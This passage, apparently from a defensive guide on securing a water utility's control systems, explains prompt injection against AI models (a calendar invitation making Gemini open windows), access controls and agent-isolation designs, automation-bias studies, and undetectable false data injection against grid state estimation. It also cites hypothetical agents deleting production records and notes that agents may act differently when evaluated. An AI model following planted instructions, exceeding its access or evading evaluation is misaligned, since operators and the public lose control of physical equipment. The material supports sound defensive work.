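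Cutting connections during an attack can itself cause an accident or a shutdown. The guide advises plants to decide beforehand which connections staff may cut and who may order it. If an intruder reaches the safety system's network, shutting the process down may be the right response. If the intruder has reached only an engineering workstation that is disconnected from the equipment, the plant may choose to keep running. The utility could cut its link to the office with little disruption, because the plant zone doesn't depend on it. Cutting the console off from the tank controller would be more serious, because the control rule would keep holding the level but nobody could change the setpoint from the console.

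Unfamiliar connections are easier to spot in plants than in offices because plant traffic changes little from day to day, with the same console polling the same controllers at the same intervals. The guide also describes granting high-level access only when someone needs it and for a short time, which operators already do for vendors' maintenance visits. If the utility's modem had worked only during approved visits, the attacker would have found it switched off. The same time limits help contain an AI tool that runs inside an engineer's remote session, although they don't restrict what the tool can do while the session is open.

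### Testing with attempts that should fail

A network drawing shows the divisions that the utility intended. To find out whether they exist, testers make attempts that should fail:

| Starting point | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer | Connect to each controller | Firewall blocks and records it |
| Office computer | Log in to the jump host with an office password | Login fails |
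| Jump host, with a valid plant account | Connect directly to a controller | Firewall blocks and records it |
| Booster controller's zone | Connect to the tank controller | Firewall blocks and records it |
| Vendor's account, outside approved hours | Log in to the jump host | Login fails |
| AI service's own machine and account | Open any connection into the plant | Firewall blocks and records it |

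A failed connection proves little if the controller was switched off or the tester used the wrong address. For each test, the testers should make the same connection from a permitted machine, such as the console, and confirm that it works. They should also check that somebody noticed the blocked attempts, since a barrier that only delays an attacker does little good without an alert. Tests that might reach an old controller are best done during a planned outage, with a single harmless read request, because unexpected traffic can disrupt it.

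These tests would not have exposed the main weakness at the Polish farms, where the attacker had administrator rights on the firewall. A tester with an ordinary account might have found every subnet closed. The utility should repeat the tests assuming the attacker has stolen credentials that give more access, first an engineer's plant account and then the firewall password. If a tester can reach all five pieces of equipment with the firewall password, the utility has a reason to let people change the firewall's settings only from a separate network.

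Testers can try longer attacks on a model of the plant without risk to the water supply, and repeat them after every change to the defences. PNNL, a US national laboratory, used a system called ALOHA to help defend a simulated water treatment plant against an attack of more than 100 steps (PNNL, 2026). The work took three hours, whereas most systems would have needed weeks just to reconstruct the attack.

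But a model contains only the connections its builders knew about, so it would not reveal the forgotten modem. Someone has to inspect the booster station for antennas and unfamiliar cables, ask each supplier what it installed, and check the phone bills for SIM cards that nobody can account for. CERT Polska recommends including private mobile networks in these tests, even though another company may run them. In that case, the utility would need the grid operator's or phone company's agreement before testing, and could make that agreement a condition of the contract.

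## How can an AI service be kept from misusing the access it has?

Dividing the network keeps outsiders away from the controllers, but an AI service that the utility has approved passes the firewall with a valid login. Suppose the utility installs an assistant that reads maintenance notes and suppliers' emails, looks up tank readings and is allowed to change the setpoint. An attacker could then change the setpoint without stealing the assistant's password, by sending an email with instructions that the assistant follows.

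### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the term with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into working software. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company allowed it to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

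Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of rights from the company and another from the customer, and no way to specify which set to use. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

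A language model with a command right is in the same position as the compiler, but capabilities help it less. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate steps, so a programmer could attach the correct capability to each. The utility's assistant has no such separate steps. It receives the operator's request, the maintenance note and the supplier's email as text, and any of them can influence its next command. A capability for the setpoint would stop the assistant from controlling anything else, but the assistant could still change the setpoint on behalf of the email's sender. It is safer to withhold the command right from any model that reads untrusted text.

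### A calendar invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make assistants powered by Google's Gemini models operate devices in a user's apartment. They put instructions in the invitation's title. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and it carried out the instructions later in the conversation. In separate demonstrations it opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. The sender had no rights over these devices and needed to know only the user's email address. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

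The assistant already had some internal separation, since its calendar component could not start its smart-home component. Only a central planning model could do that, but it read whatever the calendar component returned, including the planted text. Splitting an assistant into several agents therefore gives little protection if free text can pass between them.

The study covers 14 scenarios, including deleted calendar events, leaked emails and an unwanted video stream, and rates 10 of them high risk or worse. The likelihood ratings come from scores for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. They show that the attacks were practical in early 2025, but they don't measure how often an attempt would succeed.

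Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and added defences before the researchers published. The assistants now ask users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices, and Google improved its filters for suspicious links and planted instructions. Google says it reran the original scenarios with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked. Nassi and colleagues separately estimated that their own proposed defences would lower the risks to between very low and medium. They also advise users to switch off assistant functions they don't need, which follows the principle of least authority.

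### Why "do not write" is not an access control

Instructing the assistant never to change the setpoint without approval is the easiest defence to add, but it only makes the model less likely to act on a forbidden request. An access control blocks the request however it is worded. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on what else is in the model's input at the time.

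*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested three models from different companies that had been told to require approval before any dangerous operation on a computer. The models judged 150 cases five times each. Overall, they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Repeated judgements of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. These figures count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request. A model that asked a real operator and waited for the answer would do better.

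An attacker can also keep trying. If a planted instruction works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The same study then moved the decision outside the model. A conventional program checked each proposed operation against written rules, and in the last arrangement an operating-system sandbox also limited which files the agent could change. The table shows how often disguised attacks got through:

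| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% |
| Full set of checks outside the model | 30.8% |
| The same checks plus the sandbox | 7.7% |

The last figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect, though they were not the five the simulation had predicted. The sandbox helped so much because it restricts what a command can do, while a rule about wording can miss a rephrased command. In a plant, a controller or firewall that refuses writes serves the same purpose. If the assistant's account has no write permission, the assistant cannot change the setpoint, even if it follows an instruction in an email.

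The final arrangement refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks because the rules and the sandbox defined the permitted area differently. One researcher ran the whole experiment on a single Windows computer, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Building the service's account

Most of the parts of a safer account appear in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For a service that only needs a view right, the utility could put them together as follows:

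1. Give the service its own identity and certificate, shared with no person or other program. The historian refuses any program that is not on a register of approved identities.
2. Give that identity read-only credentials and keep them outside the model. The model asks a small connector program for "tank level, last 24 hours", and the connector adds the credential.
3. Fix the list of tools the service can use, and leave out general ones such as a command line.
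4. Check the service's permission at every call.
5. Issue access tokens (temporary digital passes) that expire when the job is done.
6. Log every call under the service's own name, in a place where the service cannot edit the log.

The second step matters because a model can repeat anything it has read. If the historian's password is in the model's instructions, an attacker can ask for it through a planted email. With the connector, the model has no password to reveal. An attacker who takes over the connector still gets the credential, so it should be read-only from the start.

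A short tool list is easier to check, but each tool still needs care. The guidance warns that a tool's results can contain instructions to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It recommends plain, standard descriptions and an approved version of each tool.

The fourth step, checking every call, prevents the misuse of stored approvals. In the guidance's fictional example, an organisation grants a customer-support agent broad access when it starts, and the agent keeps relying on those approvals. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling add-on can then use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check. At the utility, checking every call also means that when an engineer withdraws a permission, the change applies to the next request.

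Suppose the forecasting service runs once an hour and its token lasts 10 minutes. A thief who copies the token can use it for at most 10 minutes, whereas a copied password might work for months. Short-lived tokens don't help if the attacker controls the service, because the service will keep receiving new ones. They also make the service depend on the server that issues them. This dependence is acceptable for a forecasting service because the tank's control rule keeps working without a forecast.

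Separate names in the log help staff reconstruct what happened, but even a correct name can mislead them. In another of the guidance's fictional cases, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The utility's log should therefore also record which request, email or document the service was working on when it took each action.

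Logs can be incomplete as well. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The paper also reports a programming error that made two kinds of legitimate request fail every time, and these failures looked like strict security. Tests of the account should therefore include legitimate requests that ought to succeed.

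### Rules for each call

A read-only account is enough for a forecast, but some assistants also need to save files or send messages. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a way to narrow such rights. A program stands between the agent and its tools and compares each call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool and the arguments the agent may give it, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule. The utility's list could look like this:

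| Tool | Permitted arguments |
|---|---|
| Read history | Tank level, inflow or outflow, for up to 7 days |
| Save forecast | The forecast folder only |
| Send report | The duty operator only |

If a planted email leads the assistant to try to change the setpoint, the program blocks the call because no rule mentions that tool. If the assistant tries to send tank readings to a stranger, the program blocks that too, because the recipient doesn't match the rules. But if the email leads it to put a false figure in the operator's report, the program allows the call because it is within the rules. Progent limits what an agent does with its tools but doesn't check whether its text is true, which requires other defences.

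Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second set, ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed whole tools without checking their arguments was less secure and less useful on AgentDojo. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules written by hand, with more knowledge of the tools, stopped those attacks too.

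The agents in these main tests ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most planted instructions unaided, the attack success rate still fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. AgentDojo's tasks involve office work, messaging, banking and travel, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack on a plant would succeed.

For agents whose tasks change, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes updates during the task. A planted instruction could then get into the rules. To guard against this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether an update would allow any call that the old rules blocked. An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

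*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results might cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses the second objection only if the approver looks carefully. In the main tests, which assumed a careless user who approved everything, attacks succeeded slightly more often than when the system refused every expansion. The utility's forecasting service has a fixed role, so an engineer can write its few rules once and switch updates off.

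### Separating the reader from the actor

Sometimes the information needed for an action arrives in untrusted text. A supplier might email the utility that the inlet pump will be out of service on Thursday, and a useful assistant would fill the tank beforehand. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a strict principle for such cases. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow the principle to different degrees:

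| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
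| Dual model | One model reads the text but has no tools, and another has tools but never reads the text | Falsify the value that passes between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, which then processes the untrusted data | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

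The dual-model design suits the supplier's email. The reader, a model without tools, fills in a form with two fields: the pump's status ("normal", "reduced" or "stopped") and a day of the month. Ordinary code rejects any other answer. The actor, a second model that may propose setpoint changes, sees only the completed form. The form can be filled in 3 × 31 = 93 ways, so an engineer can check in advance what the actor should do for each. A malicious email could still report a false outage and cause the utility to fill its tank early, but it could not pass the actor a request for a 6-metre setpoint.

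In a stricter version, the actor never sees the value. It works with a placeholder, and ordinary code inserts the real value when the tool runs. This is useful for something the actor only has to pass on, such as an email address. It is less useful for the pump's status, because the actor needs that to decide what to do.

The split makes the system less flexible. If the supplier writes that a seal is leaking and the pump may fail within the week, the message doesn't fit the form and a person has to read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because their designs work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. The limitation matters less in a plant than in an office, because much of a plant's routine correspondence concerns a few kinds of event.

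The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also recommends separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Google's assistant shows why separate roles are not enough without something like the form. The dual-model design protects the actor only because the reader cannot send it free text.

### Measuring what an agent can bring about

A vendor may offer a "planning" or "read-only" mode, and the utility needs to know what that mode prevents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this for three coding agents in 13 configurations. It lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and identifies which combinations of participants (the user, the main assistant, a reviewing model or another agent) could bring about each one. Two of its measures describe a whole configuration. System authority is the share of the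 listed outcomes that the configuration can produce. Authority separation is the smallest number of participants needed to produce an outcome, averaged over the outcomes the configuration can produce.

| Configuration | Outcomes it can produce | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves requests | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, "Build" mode | 537 | 1.000 |
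| OpenCode, "Plan" mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a reviewing model | 552 | 2.837 |

OpenCode's "Plan" mode blocks the agent's ordinary tool for editing files but leaves it a command line, which can also edit files, so switching to this mode doesn't change which outcomes are possible. Gemini CLI's "Plan" mode removes the command line, leaving only 76 possible outcomes. Codex's full access adds just two outcomes. Its main effect is to let the assistant produce all 599 without a user's approval, compared with 53% of outcomes when a user has to approve some requests.

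The utility could apply the method to four outcomes: starting the pump, moving the setpoint, installing a new control program and changing the access rules. Under its access matrix, the operator can do the first two alone, but the other two each require someone to prepare the change and the operator to release it. The average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5.

A third measure scores each participant. It gives 1 for an outcome the participant can produce alone, 1/2 for one that needs a partner, and so on, and averages the scores over the whole list of outcomes. The operator scores (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.75, and the engineer scores 0.25. If the utility now lets an AI agent use the operator's login, the agent also scores 0.75. The average number of participants stays at 1.5, so a utility that looked only at that average would miss the change. Chen and colleagues call this kind of change replication,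 because the new agent duplicates existing authority without adding a check on it.

The measure has two limitations. It counts a reviewing model as a full participant even if the reviewer is not independent of the assistant. It also scores the forecasting service 0 because the operator can move the setpoint without it, even though a false forecast could influence the operator.

### AI tools on an engineer's laptop

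The utility can apply these controls only to AI services it knows about. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article, warns that engineers may install AI tools on their own laptops to write reports or analyse logs. Such a tool usually runs with the logged-in user's permissions, so it can open any control system dashboard or remote connection to the plant that the user can.

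The article's two examples are hypothetical, and neither involves an attacker. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes old files from a shared drive that held the plant's production records. In the other, an agent restores a broken remote connection by advising a technician to undo a software update, which reopens a security hole. The article gives no figures on how often such tools reach plant systems.

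At the utility, the jump host would not stop such a tool, because the tool acts inside a session the engineer has already opened. The log would record everything the tool does under the engineer's name. The access matrix does limit the damage, because the engineer can prepare a new control program but can't release it, so the tool can't either. But if the engineer still has an ordinary login with every right, the tool can use all of those rights.

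*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* tested AI agents that run continuously on a user's computer with access to the user's files and credentials. Each combination of three agent platforms and five models faced 406 test attacks, of which between 20% and 70% succeeded, depending on the combination. Malicious plug-ins, which run inside the agent's own software, succeeded every time on platforms without added protection, whichever model the agent used. A hardened platform cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features such as the loader for some plug-ins. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every platform, so hardening made almost no difference.

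The opinion article recommends least privilege, role-based permissions and a divided network, all of which limit the access a tool can inherit. The utility could go further and accept plant connections only from workstations that it manages and that run only approved programs. Engineers would then read email and try out new software on a different computer. This is inconvenient, and some people may look for a way around it. An approved assistant that can view the historian's copy would help engineers with reports and logs, giving them less reason to install a tool of their own.

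### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

In the May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is needed at all. Until security practices and standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containing risk and being able to undo actions over efficiency. The guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to CISA's December 2025 principles for governing AI in OT.

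The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, how likely that impact is and whether it can be reversed. Summarising shift notes would be low-risk at most plants. Changing the tank's setpoint is harder to classify, because an operator can reverse its effects only until the tank overflows.

The guidance also partly supports wider use. It recommends introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and independence as evaluations justify it, and taking access away after failures. A task's risk also depends on the limits around the agent. An agent that can set the tank level only between 2.8 and 3.2 metres is much less dangerous than one that can enter any number. Barring both from the task because the second is dangerous would lose the benefit of the first. For narrow jobs, fixed rules and the split between reader and actor already offer much stronger protection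 than an instruction to the model.

The main difficulty with widening access in phases is that a good record may not predict what happens next. The agencies note that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that evaluation methods are still developing. A year without incidents may also mean only that nobody has attacked the service yet. Good behavior so far is therefore a weaker reason for the utility to grant another command right than limits outside the agent that make even the worst permitted command tolerable.

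## Can a service that may only view data still cause physical harm?

Limits outside the model can stop an AI service from commanding equipment, but they don't stop people or programs from acting on its output. At the utility, an operator reads the forecast, a scheduling program may load it, and a thief could copy the plant data it is based on. Because authority includes effects caused through others, the forecasting service can have authority over the pump even if it only has the right to view data.

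| Route to the pump | Link that turns output into authority | Measure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator follows false advice | The operator's command right | Evidence that reaches the operator without going through the service, and a setpoint limit that also applies to operators |
| A program loads the forecast into a setpoint | The program's command right | Narrow limits on what the program accepts, or a person in its place |
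| A thief uses stolen plant data | A command right gained elsewhere | Closing the other way in (exporting less data only weakens this route) |

### An operator follows false advice

Suppose an attacker controls the forecasting service on a quiet night, when the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour. The service predicts a very busy morning and recommends a setpoint of 4.9 metres, which looks safe because the tank's rim is at 5 metres. But the control rule runs the pump at 90 cubic metres an hour when the level is on target. With the town drawing only 60, the level would settle about 17 centimetres above the setpoint, at 5.07 metres, so the tank would overflow about 2 hours 20 minutes after the operator enters the change. A high-water alarm at 4.5 metres would sound more than an hour before the overflow, but an operator who had just asked for 4.9 metres would expect that alarm.

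A limit in the console could block this route. The control rule stops the pump completely when the water is half a metre above the setpoint, so if the console rejects any setpoint above 4.4 metres, the pump stops by the time the water reaches 4.9 metres. This works only while the level sensor is accurate.

Advice can also cause harm by leaving out information. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may miss safety-related information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. False alarms also distract operators and can lead them to shut down equipment that was working properly.

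Even a correct diagnosis can come with a dangerous recommendation. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing advice from language models in industry, gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but might recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The framework evaluates the diagnosis and the action separately. When the evidence is incomplete or corrupted, the right advice may be to hold, verify or escalate.

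Some control rooms already use AI advice. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) mentions GridOptions, a tool in use at the grid operator TenneT. However, there is little evidence on how control-room staff respond to wrong advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial, with one pilot participant, of a tool that recommends actions to grid operators. Most of the useful experiments come from other kinds of work.

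### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured something close to it with seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. For each problem, the researchers randomly set the assistant to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, along with a short explanation.

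| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the problems, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure, although it includes problems on which people never asked for help. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

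Professionals trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

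An attacker could also keep a compromised forecasting service accurate for months to build trust before having it give harmful advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues did much the same with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

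Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, made an identification and then saw advice from an AI system. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to make this switch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong AI advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of a 25% threshold. In another 29, correct advice led the expert to fix a mistake.

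In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the gap, but the precaution takes little effort. The utility's operator could write down their own estimate of the morning's demand before opening the forecast.

Time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's participants followed it 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% of the time without one. The pathologists also followed it about equally often either way, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry.

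### What helps operators reject bad advice

Asking the service to explain itself is not a reliable solution. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice on manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors. A more transparent version of the aid did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations are even less useful when an attacker controls the service, because the attacker can write them too.

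Operators need to be able to check the AI's advice easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing AI suggestions were less likely to correct an error if doing so took extra effort. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance grew as people used an AI system repeatedly, and that pilots rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation, although they said they wouldn't trust AI blindly. A rule that operators must verify every forecast would therefore probably lapse within a few months. The utility could instead require a second source only when the advice would move the setpoint outside its usual range.

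A warning signal from outside the service helped in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and that the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if the utility copied this design and all three checking models read the same frozen level sensor, the models could all approve the same bad advice.

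The operator therefore needs evidence from another source. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. A mechanical float gauge on the side of the tank would be enough, if someone can see it. Georgia Tech, describing a simulated chemical plant built for security research, notes that an attacker could make readings look normal while pressure rises towards a dangerous level. Operators who know the process well are harder to fool this way.

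### A program loads the forecast into a setpoint

On the second route, nobody has to be persuaded. Suppose an engineer at the utility gets tired of copying the forecast into the console and writes a short program to do it. Every midnight, the program reads the predicted demand for the next day and calculates

setpoint = 3 + (forecast − 2,160) / 100,

with the setpoint in metres and the forecast in cubic metres. A normal day's demand is 2,160, which is 90 an hour for 24 hours. A forecast of 2,260 gives a sensible setpoint of 4 metres. A forecast of 2,460, only 14% above normal, gives 6 metres, and the tank overflows. A forecast 14% below normal gives a setpoint of zero and drains it. Neither forecast would look absurd to someone reading it, since a hot day or a public holiday could explain the change.

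The access matrix still correctly lists the AI service as having only a view right. The scheduling program holds the command right, but the service's forecast determines how the program uses it. The strict Biba rule would have prevented the program from reading a low-integrity forecast and then writing a high-integrity setpoint. An ordinary network doesn't prevent this, and the engineer may not have thought of the program as a security decision.

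The simplest way to close this route is to replace the program with an operator who enters the setpoint, though this exposes the utility to automation bias again. Alternatively, the program could keep the previous setpoint whenever a result falls outside a narrow range, such as 2.8 to 3.2 metres. A program that stops the pump whenever the service reports a fault likewise gives the service the power to stop the pump.

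Power grids use forecasts similarly, on a much larger scale. According to Wenskovitch and colleagues, machine-learning predictions of demand, wind and solar output help schedule generation and price electricity. Staff and other software may check the schedules before any generator responds, but an owner can't assume they do. An engineer at the utility could find out by changing a test forecast by a small, harmless amount and seeing whether any setpoint moves.

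### When the readings themselves are false

Both routes can start without an attack on the AI service, because false readings can produce a false forecast. A common defence is to install more meters than the calculation needs and check that their readings agree. Power grids do this through state estimation, which calculates the condition of the whole grid from many meters. Operators typically use the results to analyse what would happen if equipment failed, which helps them decide how to run the grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows how the meters relate to each other can change the results without triggering the check.

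They use a linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e.

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities, and *e* is the list of meter errors. The matrix *H* shows how each reading depends on the unknown quantities. The least-squares estimate is the set of values that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. The estimate implies a value for every meter, and the differences between these values and the actual readings form the residual. The system suspects a bad reading if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

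Now suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, *a*, to the readings and chooses *a* = *Hc* for some list of errors *c*. The formula for the estimate turns *Hc* into *c*, so the estimate becomes x̂ + *c*. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. The errors in *c* can be as large as the attacker likes, and the residual test will not detect them.

In a small example, the utility has a meter on each of two water mains, which carry 40 and 20 cubic metres an hour. A third meter, on the pipe that feeds them both, reads 60. The unknowns are the flows in the two mains, and the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The three meters are equally accurate.

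| Readings | Estimated flows in the two mains | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 60 (true) | 40, 20 | 0 |
| 50, 20, 70 | 50, 20 | 0 |
| 50, 20, 60 | 46.7, 16.7 | 5.8 |

In the second row, the attacker added 10 to the first main and 10 to the total, which is *Hc* with *c* = (10, 0). The numbers still add up, so the false readings pass. In the third row, the attacker changed only the first main, so the two flows add up to 10 more than the total. The least-squares estimate spreads this discrepancy equally, so each meter's reading differs from its estimate by 3.33, and √(3 × 3.33²) is about 5.8. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre an hour and the utility accepts one false alarm in 100 tests, the threshold is about 2.6, so the third set of readings raises an alarm.

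If ordinary errors are negligible, an attacker who controls one meter can shift its reading by only about 4.5 before the residual exceeds this threshold. An attacker who controls any two meters has no such limit. For example, readings of 50, 10 and 60 also pass, because the attacker has moved 10 from one main to the other. Liu and colleagues proved that control of *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough for an undetected attack, which here is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

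An attacker may need far fewer meters in a large network. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to plant a chosen error in one chosen quantity. Finding an attack that used at most 12 meters there took about 17 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. These tests covered only a simplified linear model, and the attacker needed both *H* and a way to alter the readings, neither of which is easy to get. The tests show that the estimate can be wrong without triggering an alarm, but they didn't measure physical damage.

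### Why meters that check each other need separate accounts and zones

Extra meters protect the utility only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. If one maintenance account can change the settings of both the first main's meter and the meter that measures the total, an attacker needs only one stolen password to produce the readings 50, 20 and 70. Putting both meters in the same zone creates the same weakness if an intruder on one can reach the other. Meters that check each other should therefore have different accounts and be in different zones.

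If all three readings pass through the historian before they are compared, whoever controls the historian can alter them together. The utility could instead send the total directly to a separate monitoring computer, with its own account, and compare it there with the other two. Altered readings could also cause a command gate that relies on the historian to make the wrong decision.

Researchers later looked for ways to protect the estimate when separating every meter would cost too much. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews early proposals, including one that identifies which meters most need protection. In the utility's example, protecting any two meters is enough, because no attack of the form *Hc* changes only one reading. Another proposal was to use the generalised likelihood ratio test, a different statistical test for bad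 data. According to the review, several of these methods dealt only with the simplified linear model.

The weakness remains in a more realistic model. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, studied the full non-linear equations for alternating current and showed that residual tests can still fail when the false readings obey those equations. They call for defences beyond checking that measurements are consistent.

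The utility could also compare the meters with the tank's level over time, though this too is a consistency test. If the total reads 70 when the true figure is 60, the tank should lose an extra 10 cubic metres every hour according to the meters, which would lower its level by an extra 10 centimetres. A level sensor in a separate zone would show that the level had not fallen by that extra amount. But the check would not catch readings of 50, 10 and 60, because the total is still correct. The utility would need another independent meter on one of the mains to detect that attack.

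### What stolen plant data adds

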